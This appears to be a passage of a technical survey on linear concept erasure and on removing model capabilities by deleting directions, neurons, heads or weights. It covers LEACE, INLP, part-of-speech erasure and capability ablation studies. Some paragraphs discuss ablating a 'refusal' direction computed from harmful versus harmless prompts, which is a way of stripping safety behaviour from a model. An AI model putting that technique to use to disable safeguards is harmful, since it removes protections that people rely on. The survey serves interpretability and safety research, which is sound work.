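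### Equal class means

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that the following conditions are equivalent:

- No linear probe predicts the label better than the best constant guess.
- The activations have the same mean in every class.
- Every entry of the activation vector has zero covariance with the label.

"Better" here means a lower average loss, for any loss that is convex in the probe's output. Researchers normally train probes with losses of this kind.

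If all classes have the same mean, then for any convex loss, no linear probe has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction. A linear probe computes a score *Ax* + *b*, so its average score on a class equals its score at the class mean. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over a set of scores is at least the loss at the average score (Jensen's inequality). Replacing every example with its class mean therefore never increases the probe's average loss. If the class means are equal, this replacement turns every example into the same point, so the probe gives them all the same score.

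Conversely, if two class means differ, a linear probe can do better than the best constant guess. Adding a tiny weight along the difference between the means to that guess moves the two classes' average scores apart in the right direction, which lowers the loss.

The link to covariance is a single line of algebra. Let *z*ⱼ be 1 for examples in class *j* and 0 for all others. For any entry *x*ᵢ of the activation,

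Cov(*x*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) = P(class *j*) × (mean of *x*ᵢ in class *j* − overall mean of *x*ᵢ)

This is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean.

An edit *x* → *Px* + *b* therefore erases the label if and only if the matrix *P* maps the covariance between activations and label to zero. With *k* classes, that covariance spans at most *k* − 1 directions, because the deviations of the class means from the overall mean, weighted by class size, sum to zero. Erasing a label with two values requires removing only one direction, the difference between the two class means.

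Ablating the difference in means between two classes therefore removes all linear information about which class an input belongs to. Arditi and colleagues' refusal edit is of this type, since they computed their direction from prompts labelled "harmful" and "harmless". However, they took the direction from one place in the model and ablated it at every layer, and complete linear erasure is guaranteed only where they computed the class means.

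### The smallest edit

Many edits equalise the class means. Setting every activation to zero does so too, but it destroys everything else. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the edit that equalises the means with the smallest mean squared change to the activations:

*x*′ = *x* − *W*⁻¹ Π *W* (*x* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the mean activation and *W* = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. (If some directions have no variance, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.) The formula works in three steps:

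1. **Whiten.** Subtract the mean and multiply by *W*. The activations now have variance 1 in every direction, and their coordinates are uncorrelated.
2. **Project.** Apply Π, which picks out the part of the whitened activation that covaries with the label.
3. **Unwhiten.** Convert that part back to the original coordinates with *W*⁻¹ and subtract it from *x*.

Whitening makes the result optimal. In whitened coordinates, the part that covaries with the label is uncorrelated with the rest, so the rest can't help to reconstruct it, and the best edit deletes it. In the original coordinates, a deleted entry may be correlated with a remaining one, which can then be used to restore some of what was deleted without bringing the label back.

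As an example, take activations with two entries. Each has variance 2, their covariance is 1, and the overall mean is zero. The label is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The covariance between activation and label is then *a* = (1, 0). For a label with two values, the three steps collapse into

*x*′ = *x* − *a* × (*a*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − *μ*)) / (*a*ᵀΣ⁻¹*a*)

Inverting Σ gives *a*ᵀΣ⁻¹ = (2/3, −1/3) and *a*ᵀΣ⁻¹*a* = 2/3. The fraction is therefore *x*₁ − *x*₂/2, and LEACE subtracts it from the first entry:

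(*x*₁, *x*₂) → (*x*₂/2, *x*₂)

Orthogonal ablation, the ordinary directional ablation of *a*, gives (0, *x*₂). An activation at (3, 2) moves to (1, 2) under LEACE and to (0, 2) under ablation. Both edits equalise the class means, because each result depends only on *x*₂, which averages zero in both classes.

LEACE changes the activations less than ablation does. Its mean squared change is the average of (*x*₁ − *x*₂/2)², which is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while ablation's is the average of *x*₁², which is 2. LEACE's change is smaller because *x*₂/2 is the best linear estimate of *x*₁ from *x*₂, and *x*₂ carries no linear information about the label.

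This projection is called oblique because it moves each point along (1, 0) to the line *x*₁ = *x*₂/2, which is not perpendicular to that movement. An orthogonal projection moves points at right angles to the line where they land. The theorem fixes which direction an edit must remove but not where the points must land, so LEACE can use the line that preserves the most.

The formula also uses both kinds of direction that Sadeghi and Becker compared. LEACE moves activations along the difference in means, by a distance computed using Σ⁻¹*a*, the direction of a probe that corrects for how the examples spread out.

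*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that if two erasers delete the same directions, linear models retrained to optimality on their outputs without regularisation will make identical predictions. In the example, (*x*₂/2, *x*₂) and (0, *x*₂) both contain only *x*₂, so a retrained linear probe can extract the same information from either. But the later layers of a language model aren't retrained after an edit. Their weights were trained on unedited values of *x*₁, which LEACE approximates more closely than setting *x*₁ to zero does.

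### Why repeated probing removes too much

Elazar and colleagues' BERT experiments use iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes the directions it uses from the model's representations. The process stops once a probe's accuracy is within one percentage point of that achieved by always guessing the most common class.

INLP deletes the directions that a probe uses, which usually differ from the directions between the class means. In the two-entry example, a least-squares probe has weights along (2, −1). Deleting that direction moves the class means from ±(1, 0) to ±(0.2, 0.4). The means still differ, so the label remains detectable and INLP needs a second round, which deletes the only remaining direction and sets every activation to (0, 0). The mean squared change is 4, compared with 1.5 for LEACE. INLP also removes *x*₂, even though it carried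 no linear information about the label.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in BERT. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer at a time, LEACE removed 17 directions, one fewer than the number of tags. INLP removed 18 per round. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, nearly half, and probes could still predict the tags more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

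The erasure method also changed where the concept appeared to be located. INLP harmed word prediction most at layer 6, while LEACE harmed it most at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues trust the LEACE result more, because INLP removes hundreds of dimensions, which could itself explain the damage at layer 6.

Elazar and colleagues measured how much unrelated information INLP destroys by giving the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs after the deletion and retraining its output layer. If INLP had removed only the label information, this should restore the model's accuracy in predicting words. For a coarser set of part-of-speech tags, accuracy recovered from 62% to 97%, slightly above the original 94% because the retraining itself helped a little. But for the grammatical relations between words, INLP had deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions and accuracy had fallen from 94% to 7%. Restoring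 the labels raised it to only 74%, so the deletion had also removed other information that BERT used to predict words.

### What a small erasure costs

Two experiments with LEACE show that a well-chosen edit can do little unintended damage. In one, Belrose and colleagues took BERT's final activations for short biographies labelled with the subject's gender and profession. They erased gender with a rank-one edit, then tested how well a linear classifier could still predict profession.

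Gender prediction fell to chance, while profession accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The classifier also became less biased, as measured by the gap between the shares of women and men in each profession whose profession it identified correctly. The root mean square of this gap across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between the gap and the proportion of women in each profession fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

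Part of the improvement disappeared when the team refitted the classifier to the edited activations. Accuracy rose slightly, to 78.1%, but the gap also rose, to 0.158. The edited activations evidently still contained some information related to gender that the refitted classifier could use.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* explains why this is hard to avoid when the concept and the task are correlated. Suppose 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and the rest are surgeons, with the proportions reversed for men. If nurses average *n* on some score and surgeons average *s*, regardless of gender, then women average 0.8*n* + 0.2*s* and men average 0.2*n* + 0.8*s*. These averages are equal only if *n* = *s*, and then the score no longer distinguishes the professions. So any edit that equalises the overall averages for men and women but preserves the difference between professions must create or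 leave a gender difference within at least one profession. The paper proves a more general version that holds even for perfect erasure, linear or not.

The other experiment concerns document embeddings, which represent each text as a single vector so that a computer can find or group similar texts. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) observed that these vectors often group texts by source rather than topic. They used LEACE to erase each text's source or language from the embeddings of ten models.

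Some of the improvements were very large. Given a Swiss court summary in German or Italian, the E5-large model ranked the summary of the same case in the other language first 17.5% of the time before the team erased language, and 82.6% of the time afterwards. In a mixture of congressional bills and newspaper articles, erasing each text's source helped all ten models group the texts by topic more accurately. Erasure helped most where the direction of greatest variance accounted for a large share of the total variance. In the Swiss data, that direction separated German from French almost perfectly.

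Fan and colleagues also tested whether erasure harms performance on unrelated tasks. They applied erasers fitted to one collection to two models on 16 tasks in legal search, news search and sentence similarity. The largest fall in any score was 0.009, on scales where a perfect score is 1. On 28 more tasks that involved matching translations, erasing language never lowered a score by more than 0.01. The paper says that erasure never reduced performance on the translation tasks, which is accurate apart from these tiny losses.

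Removing a single direction can still do great damage, depending on which direction it is. As a comparison, the team deleted the direction of greatest variance instead of the one direction that LEACE chose, and performance on the same legal search tasks collapsed. E5-base's score for finding documents about corporate lobbying fell from 0.915 to 0.012 with the direction from one collection and to 0.004 with the direction from another.

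Erasure also needs good labels. Erasing the source of news articles brought no improvement when the articles came from dozens of sources with only a few articles each. Both experiments edited a model's final output, where no later layers could respond to the change.

### Information that linear probes miss

Information about a concept can remain even when the class means are equal. Suppose one entry of the activation is always 0 for negative examples and is −1 or 1, equally often, for positive ones. Both classes average 0, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing from this entry. But squaring the entry separates the classes perfectly. A hand-picked threshold of 0.5 on the original entry would also classify 75% of examples correctly if the classes were the same size. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers the losses used in training but not accuracy.

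Transformer layers contain nonlinear steps, so they can use information that linear erasure leaves behind. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) tested linear erasure in models that transcribe speech, removing the speaker's gender from the input to each layer. Linear probes on the edited input then performed near chance, but nonlinear probes still detected gender, especially in the early layers.

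Stronger erasure methods exist, but they involve tradeoffs. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes the usual choice as one between linear methods, which are provable but incomplete, and nonlinear methods, which remove more in practice but offer limited guarantees. It proposes a nonlinear method with guarantees under stated conditions on the data. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that a concept became steadily harder to recover as its method preserved fewer dimensions, so more complete removal meant deleting more of the activation.

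Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no method can prevent every nonlinear probe from recovering a concept without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a network could store the concept in encrypted form, so that the information would be present but computationally infeasible to find.

A nonlinear probe's failure is also weak evidence that a concept has gone. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports a test in which small neural networks did no better than chance at recovering the concept after erasure, but another kind of nonlinear classifier reached about 80% accuracy. After a further step reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the other classifier. They had failed earlier because the concept was hard to learn from the data in its original form.

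Even the linear guarantee is exact only for the examples used to fit the eraser. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, tested erasure on seven traits, including sycophancy and humour, in three chat models with up to 8 billion parameters. They fitted each eraser on 120 examples, trained a new probe on 40 others and tested it on a final 40. The average accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, was:

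| Edit | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.893 |
| LEACE, 1 direction | 0.663 |
| INLP, 20 directions | 0.669 |
| Random, 1 direction | 0.893 |
| Random, 20 directions | 0.891 |

One LEACE direction hid the traits as well as 20 INLP directions did, but neither edit reduced accuracy to chance. Estimation error is a likely cause, since 120 examples are far too few to measure the covariance of activations with thousands of dimensions.

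### Later layers can rebuild the concept

Later layers may restore what an edit at one layer removed. In the speech models, most layers recovered gender after it had been linearly erased from their input, but the last two recovered none of it. Every operation after the last layer is linear, so any nonlinear trace of gender that remained there could not affect the transcription.

Recovery in BERT also depended on which layer was edited. Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer and trained probes on all the later ones. The probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy when the edit was in any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points when it was in a later layer. The pattern reversed when the word itself was hidden from the model. After erasure at the second layer, probes on later layers never exceeded 42% accuracy.

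The clearest case of a model rebuilding an erased concept comes from a transformer trained on observations of galaxies. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) erased a galaxy's spatial extent, or how widely its light is spread, from the output of the model's first block. Because spatial extent is a number rather than a class, they scored each probe by the share of variance it explained. Erasing one direction with LEACE reduced that share from 0.903 to 0. Immediately after the next block's attention step, it was back at 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model.

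Attention may explain how this happened. The team fitted the eraser to the average activation over all of a galaxy's tokens, but attention weights tokens unequally, so a property erased from the plain average can still appear in a weighted one.

The rebuilt information was an imperfect replacement. When linear probes at the end of the model predicted redshift, which indicates a galaxy's distance, their score fell from 0.918 to 0.865. That drop was about five times the one caused by a control eraser fitted to shuffled labels. So an erased concept can be fully readable again one layer later even though erasing it did lasting damage to something that depends on it.

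Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer to stop later layers from restoring the concept. They call this procedure concept scrubbing. They erase the concept at the first layer, run the edited activations through to the second, fit a new eraser there, and repeat this for each later layer. Fitting all the erasers to the unedited model could fail because each edit changes the activations in later layers.

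Oblique projections can make activations longer. At certain layers in some models, repeated erasure made the activations grow until the computation broke down. The team fixed this by blending LEACE with just enough of an orthogonal projection to stop the total variance from increasing. The blend still erases the concept because both matrices send the covariance to zero, so their weighted average does too.

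### Decoding and behaviour can come apart

Probe scores after an edit do not show what the edit did to the model's behaviour. Razdan and Balamurugan demonstrate this with a conceptor, a soft filter that shrinks some directions without deleting any. Shrinking is invertible, so if the filter multiplies a component by 0.01, a refitted probe can multiply its weight on that component by 100 and produce the same score. In their experiments, probe accuracy was 0.893 both with and without the filter.

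The rest of the language model cannot compensate in this way, because its weights are fixed. If later layers depend on the component that shrank, the behaviour may change a great deal while the refitted probe's accuracy stays the same.

Razdan and Balamurugan also generated text with a version of the edit that pushed activations away from a trait's average, with and without the filter. Both versions were invertible, so neither removed any information that a refitted linear readout could use, but 285 of 480 pairs of responses still differed in wording. The filter had no consistent effect on how strongly the responses expressed the traits. Average differences were between −4.75 and 5.25 points on a 100-point scale, and every confidence interval included zero.

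Erasing a concept does not always harm a model's performance. Elazar and colleagues erased phrase boundaries from BERT, and it became no worse at predicting words. Razdan and Balamurugan did not generate text after applying LEACE or INLP, so their lower probe scores are not evidence that the models became less sycophantic or humorous.

### The theorem applies to any label

The proof holds whatever the label means. "Refused or complied", "noun or not a noun" and "solved the equation or failed" each have two values, so one direction is enough to erase any of them linearly at a given layer. This is true even of labels assigned by tossing a coin, because the two groups in any finite set of examples will have slightly different means, and a rank-one edit will equalise them.

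One direction can therefore erase the distinction between harmful and harmless requests because there are only two labels. This is not a finding about safety training, and it does not suggest that the training was shallow. The refusal result is informative because the models' behaviour changed while most of their other scores barely moved, which the theorem could not have predicted.

The label also determines what an edit removes, whatever researchers call the direction. Erasure removes every average difference between the two sets of examples. If the harmful requests are longer or more often about chemistry, erasure also removes some of that information.

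This makes it hard to choose a label for a capability. Someone could label a model's activations by whether it went on to solve each maths problem, and LEACE would remove one direction so that no linear classifier could predict the label. But the problems a model solves are mostly easier than those it fails, so the direction might represent difficulty. Deleting it could remove information about which problems are hard without making the model any worse at maths.

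## Can a capability be removed by deleting a few directions or weights?

Part of speech is a good test of whether deleting a few directions can remove a capability, because a model needs to distinguish nouns from verbs to write grammatical sentences. It is also easier to label than mathematical ability, since it is usually clear whether a word is a noun or a verb, and software can tag millions of words.

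### Erasing part of speech from every layer

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from the input to every layer of seven LLaMA and Pythia models. They fitted the erasers on about four million tokens of text similar to each model's training data, and tested the edited models on another four million. As in the BERT experiment, the edit removes about 17 directions per layer, or about 0.4% of the 4,096 dimensions in LLaMA 7B's activations.

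They scored the models in bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. At *b* bits per byte, the model gives each byte of the real text a typical probability of 2^(−*b*), so one extra bit halves that probability. The results for five of the models were:

| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Word frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
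| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The last column is the score for predicting each token from how common it is, with no context. SAL is an older erasure method that doesn't adjust for correlations between the entries of the activation vector.

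For a typical six-byte word, the unedited LLaMA 7B gives the correct word a probability of about 1 in 18, and the edited model about 1 in 1,300. For Pythia 12B, the probability falls from 1 in 13 to 1 in 600,000, which is worse than the 1 in 64,000 that word frequency alone would give. The edited LLaMA models still do better than word frequency, but they lose 47% to 59% of their advantage over it.

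A low-rank edit can therefore ruin a capability. The argument that safety is shallow rests on the premise that capabilities do not depend on a few linear directions, and that premise is false for grammatical prediction.

The models were scored only on predicting general text, which draws on nearly everything a model can do, so the result does not show that they lost one skill and kept the rest. Pythia 12B did worse than it would have by predicting from word frequency alone, which a model without part-of-speech information could still do. This suggests that the edit also disrupted computation that needs no grammar. Belrose and colleagues call for further tests on much narrower concepts, with behavioural measures of what changed.

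The comparison with SAL supports the same conclusion. SAL and LEACE both equalise the class means, yet SAL raised LLaMA 7B's loss by 2.55 bits per byte and LEACE by only 1.04. More than half of SAL's damage therefore came from how it deletes the information. Some of LEACE's damage may also be avoidable, since the theorem guarantees only the smallest change to the activations, not to the model's behaviour.

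The random control also has a weakness, because it matches the number of directions but not how much the activations vary along them. Seventeen random directions out of 4,096 carry about 0.4% of the variance on average, and the directions that separate nouns from verbs probably carry much more. This difference can matter a lot. In Fan and colleagues' experiment with document embeddings, deleting the one direction of greatest variance ruined legal search. A stricter control would delete directions that are unrelated to grammar but carry as much variance as the grammatical ones.

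No edit could remove grammar as cleanly as refusal, because other tasks depend on grammar. A model must parse a history question to answer it, so a model without grammar will fail at history even if it retains every fact. Answering MMLU questions, by contrast, requires no refusals. The collateral damage from removing a behaviour therefore depends partly on how many other tasks use it, which makes the damage weaker evidence than it seems of how firmly training has established the behaviour.

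### Syntax in small translation and parsing models

A study of much smaller models has a better check for collateral damage. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained six-layer transformers from scratch on 80,000 artificial English sentences. Some models translated the sentences into Japanese, and others turned them into logical formulas (semantic parsing).

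In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table." In the test sentences, they modified nouns in other roles, such as the indirect object in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat." To get these right, a model has to combine familiar structures in a new way.

With indirect objects, the full models got 47% of translations and 55% of formulas right. Kumon and Yanaka switched off some of the weights in each model and found a subnetwork that scored about 91%. They then used LEACE at every layer to erase either phrase boundaries or the grammatical relations between words. The subnetworks' accuracy fell to almost zero, except when they erased grammatical relations from the translation model.

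To check whether vocabulary survived, they trained a linear classifier to translate individual content words from the activations at the end of the encoder, the half of the model that processes the English sentence. The classifier translated every content word correctly in 87.9% of sentences before the edit, 83.8% after they erased phrase boundaries, and 89.3% after they erased grammatical relations. Erasing phrase boundaries left the model unable to translate the sentences, but its activations still held nearly all the information about what the words meant.

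This is the closest parallel to the refusal result among capabilities, because a linear erasure removes one ability and mostly spares another. It is still weaker evidence in several ways:

- The score counts an output as correct only if it matches the answer exactly. One wrong word counts the same as gibberish, so a fall to zero may exaggerate the loss.
- The vocabulary test shows what a new classifier can read from the activations, and not what the model can still do with them.
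- Kumon and Yanaka compared different kinds of syntax but did not report erasing random directions.
- The models knew only 767 words, and the result may not carry over to large ones.

Erasing only the phrase boundaries around modified indirect objects lowered accuracy much less than erasing all phrase boundaries, even though a model that solved the task by rule would need those boundaries. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the subnetwork also had a method that did not follow the syntax. On sentences with a modified subject, erasing the information about modified direct objects raised accuracy considerably, especially in parsing. The models had apparently overfitted to the pattern in their training data, and the edit removed that interference.

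### Small edits that break everything

A tiny edit can also damage a model's abilities in general rather than remove a specific skill. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that setting a single weight to zero, out of billions, can stop a model from writing coherent text. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, rose about a thousandfold, and accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell to the level of guessing. Deleting thousands of other unusually large weights together lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points.

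This edit changes far fewer values than the refusal edit. All capabilities fail together because they depend on a computation that passes through the edited weight, not because that weight contains the model's knowledge. The result is evidence against the claim that capabilities are robust to small changes in the weights, but it does not show whether anyone can remove a chosen capability without removing the others.

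Larger edits can cause a similar collapse that looks more selective than it is. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed whole components from two small hybrid models, which combine ordinary attention with methods of passing information between tokens that need less computation. One of them, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has 24 layers, six of which use ordinary attention. Skipping either those six layers or the other 18 reduced its score on GSM8K mathematics problems from 35% to 0%. Borobia and colleagues call mathematical reasoning the "most fragile capability" in their evaluations.

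But the model's other abilities collapsed too. Without its attention layers, its MMLU score fell from 48.9% to 21.4%, and its ARC score from 74.2% to 22.7%. Guessing scores about 25% on both, so the model did no better than chance. Its GSM8K score fell further only because GSM8K questions require a number rather than a choice among four options, so guesses are rarely right.

The choice of layers barely affected accuracy either. Skipping the six attention layers left average accuracy at 21.0% across five tests, and skipping six random layers left it at 20.6%. Neither edit is small, since six layers are a quarter of the model's total. The two edits differed more in perplexity, which rose from 7.6 to 625 without the attention layers and to an average of 41,154 without six random layers. That average depends heavily on whether the first layer is among those skipped. Perplexity reached 204,370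 in one trial that skipped it and averaged about 350 in trials that kept it.

Borobia and colleagues found a more selective effect in Falcon-H1-0.5B, where attention and the cheaper mechanism run side by side in each of 36 blocks. They switched off attention in a third of the blocks at a time:

| Attention switched off in | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocks | 40.0% | 56.8% | 73.6% |
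| First third | 4.0% | 27.8% | 24.4% |
| Middle third | 0.0% | 44.1% | 55.5% |
| Last third | 26.0% | 55.3% | 65.9% |

With the middle third switched off, the model solved none of 50 mathematics problems but kept about 60% of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU and ARC. Borobia and colleagues suggest that attention in these blocks is critical specifically for mathematical reasoning.

A simpler explanation is that solving a word problem takes several steps, and one mistake usually spoils the answer. If a model gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, it solves about 35% of problems (0.9¹⁰). At 60% per step, it solves about 0.6%. A moderate decline in all abilities can look like a complete loss of mathematical ability. Distinguishing the two explanations would require testing single steps, or a long task without mathematics.

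### Neurons for language and for physical reasoning

The best evidence that capabilities are separable in large models comes from neurons, meaning the entries of the hidden layer inside an MLP. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. It grouped the tasks into language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, following the networks that neuroscientists distinguish in the human brain.

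Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Han and colleagues estimate how much a neuron matters by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two problems by how much a small change in that activation would alter the model's preference for the right answer. For example, if a neuron's activation is 3 on the first problem and 1 on the second, and raising it by 1 strengthens the preference by 0.5, its score is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. A neuron scores zero if it has no effect on the answer, even if it responds strongly, or if its activation is the same on both problems.

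They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with the values from the alternative problem, and measured accuracy on every other task. In Llama 3.1 70B, 0.1% is about 2,300 neurons. Averaged over the six models, the falls in accuracy were:

| Neurons selected for | Other tasks of the same kind | Tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
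| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The first column excludes the task used to choose the neurons. Neurons chosen for subject–verb agreement, for instance, also mattered for other grammatical tasks, which is good evidence of a shared skill. The text the models wrote after the edits is consistent with the scores. They made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned correctly without the language neurons, and wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions without the physical-reasoning neurons.

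Han and colleagues replaced neurons' activations with values from a problem with a different answer. The effect probably didn't come mainly from feeding the model the wrong answer, because they got similar results when they set the neurons to zero or to their average. The finer divisions between kinds of task also seem to depend on being able to do the tasks, not just on shared vocabulary, such as words for objects in physical problems and feelings in social ones. GPT-2 can represent those word meanings but can't solve the reasoning tasks, and its important neurons separated only language from everything else.

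These edits did not come close to removing a skill completely. The largest average loss, in formal reasoning, was about a third. Each test requires only one short answer, so the tests would miss damage that appears only in longer work. Still, language was much more separable here than the part-of-speech experiment suggested. Erasing part of speech removes every average difference between nouns, verbs and other words from every layer, including whatever meaning goes with those differences. Han and colleagues instead deleted neurons selected for their effect on particular grammatical choices, such as "is" or "are", and left the other information in place.

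In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for weights that matter for mathematics but not for other abilities. Their method scores each weight by its size and the size of its input while the model solves mathematics problems. It selects the highest-scoring weights, except any that also rank highly on other tasks. Deleting the selected weights removed much of the models' mathematical ability and had little effect on tests of other abilities, while a slight increase in their size improved mathematical performance. The exclusion step probably explains much of this selectivity, because the weights that matter most for mathematics would otherwise include ones that matter for everything, such as the super weight.

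### Heads for learning from examples and for logic

Some attention heads matter for particular tasks. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts that show a task by example, such as a list of words with their opposites. It found that a small number of heads carry a compact vector that represents the task. Adding this vector to the activations on a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task.

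*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) then ablated these heads and found that models' ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt depends mainly on them, especially in larger models. But a vector that makes a model produce opposites selects a task the model can already do, and does not contain the opposites themselves. Deleting the heads that carry the vector removes one way of selecting the task.

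In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined how language models solve short logic puzzles. In a typical puzzle, A is true, B is false, C is defined as "not A or not B", and the model must give the value of C, which is true. They identified three types of attention head. Splitting heads attend to the commas between clauses, transmission heads gather a clause's information at its last token, and fact-retrieval heads attend from the question or expression back to the stated truth values.

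They replaced the output of the top heads of each type with an average and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. For Qwen3-14B, with the facts given before the question, the changes were:

| Heads ablated | Fact-retrieval | Transmission | Splitting | Random others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.09 | +0.02 |
| 16 | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
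| 32 | −0.58 | −0.51 | −0.21 | +0.05 |
| 64 | −0.74 | −0.72 | −0.39 | +0.04 |

Qwen3-14B has 1,600 heads, so eight is 0.5% of them and 64 is 4%. Removing 64 random heads did not harm the model's logic, which makes the random control strong here. The control is weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where the three types of head had nearly the same effect, and in Mistral 7B, where removing even random heads did heavy damage.

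The control shows that these heads matter more for logic than other heads do. It doesn't show whether they matter for other tasks, because Chen and colleagues tested only the puzzles. Looking up a value stated earlier in the text is useful for many tasks, such as answering questions about a document, so deleting fact-retrieval heads may well damage those too.

### Features for a country or its capital

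Factual knowledge can be separated into even smaller parts. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For Gemma 2-2B, the dictionary has 16,384 features at each layer. Each feature adds its own direction to the activation.

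Deng and colleagues linked features in neighbouring layers when their activations rose and fell together, and dropped features that were active on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text. For most prompts, two or three of the resulting groups had a large effect on the answer. For a question about China's capital, one group represented China and another the relation "capital city".

Before the edit, the model gave Beijing a probability of 97%. Deleting the China group changed its top answers to Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (9.5%), which are capitals of other countries. Deleting the capital-city group left no answer above 12%. The leading candidates then included "the", "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai", so the model still gave answers related to China but no longer singled out its capital.

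Editing these groups could also replace one piece of information with another. Deleting the group for one country and amplifying the group for a second made the model answer about the second country 96% of the time. Switching the relation, for example from capital to language, worked 93% of the time, and switching both worked 90% of the time. The groups came from prompts with worked examples, but these tests used differently worded questions without examples, so the effect does not depend on one template.

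Other tasks were less separable. In tasks that change a verb, switching the verb worked 48% of the time and switching the relation only 23%. Switching the relation to synonym, antonym or past tense never worked, but switching it to the verb's first letter worked 81% of the time. "Translate into French" was easy to isolate, with a 95% success rate, so the difference isn't simply between facts and language.

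Deng and colleagues report that deleting a group often preserves performance in other contexts. They tested only 10 countries, 11 English words and 8 verbs, all of which the model handled perfectly before the edit. Deleting the China group probably left the model's stored facts about China intact. The edit removed the signal that the question was about China, which the model needed to retrieve the answer.

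Even if linking countries to their capitals takes a full matrix with thousands of directions, as suggested earlier, the model must also represent which relation the question is about, and that representation can depend on a much smaller set of features. An edit that removes it stops the model from answering without changing the stored links.

### Training an edit to remove a capability

The experiments above look for the parts of a model that a capability uses and then delete them. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, train the edit itself. They leave the original weights fixed and add a correction to the matrices in each layer's attention and MLP components. For a matrix *W*, input *x* and rank *r*, the new output is

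*W x* + (α/*r*) *B A x*

where *A* has *r* rows, *B* has *r* columns, and α is a constant, set to 16. The correction reads only *r* numbers from the input and writes along only *r* directions. Fu and colleagues use a rank of 2. That is two directions for each matrix, though, and each layer has seven matrices with separate corrections. The permanent version of the refusal edit is tighter, because it deletes the same one direction from everything the layers write.

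To remove a capability, training lowers the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, on questions such as "Translate 'cat' to French", with "chat" as the right answer and "chien" as the wrong one. A penalty keeps the correction small on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues did this separately for 24 capabilities in a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. Each row below is therefore a different edited model:

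| Capability targeted | Accuracy on it before | After | Average over 24 tasks (49.7% before) | Perplexity (11.12 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100% | 0% | 51.6% | 11.11 |
| Translation | 82.5% | 57.5% | 51.3% | 11.05 |
| Common sense | 94.9% | 56.4% | 37.9% | 12.42 |
| World knowledge | 76.3% | 65.8% | 45.4% | 12.36 |
| Language understanding | 100% | 96.7% | 47.7% | 13.55 |
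| Language generation | 100% | 77.8% | 41.5% | 50.60 |
| Spatial reasoning | 72.5% | 75.0% | 51.9% | 11.04 |

The translation result is a good example of selective loss, because the edit removed about three quarters of the model's above-chance accuracy while its other abilities did not decline. Accuracy here is the share of questions on which the model ranks the right answer above the wrong one, so guessing gives 50%.

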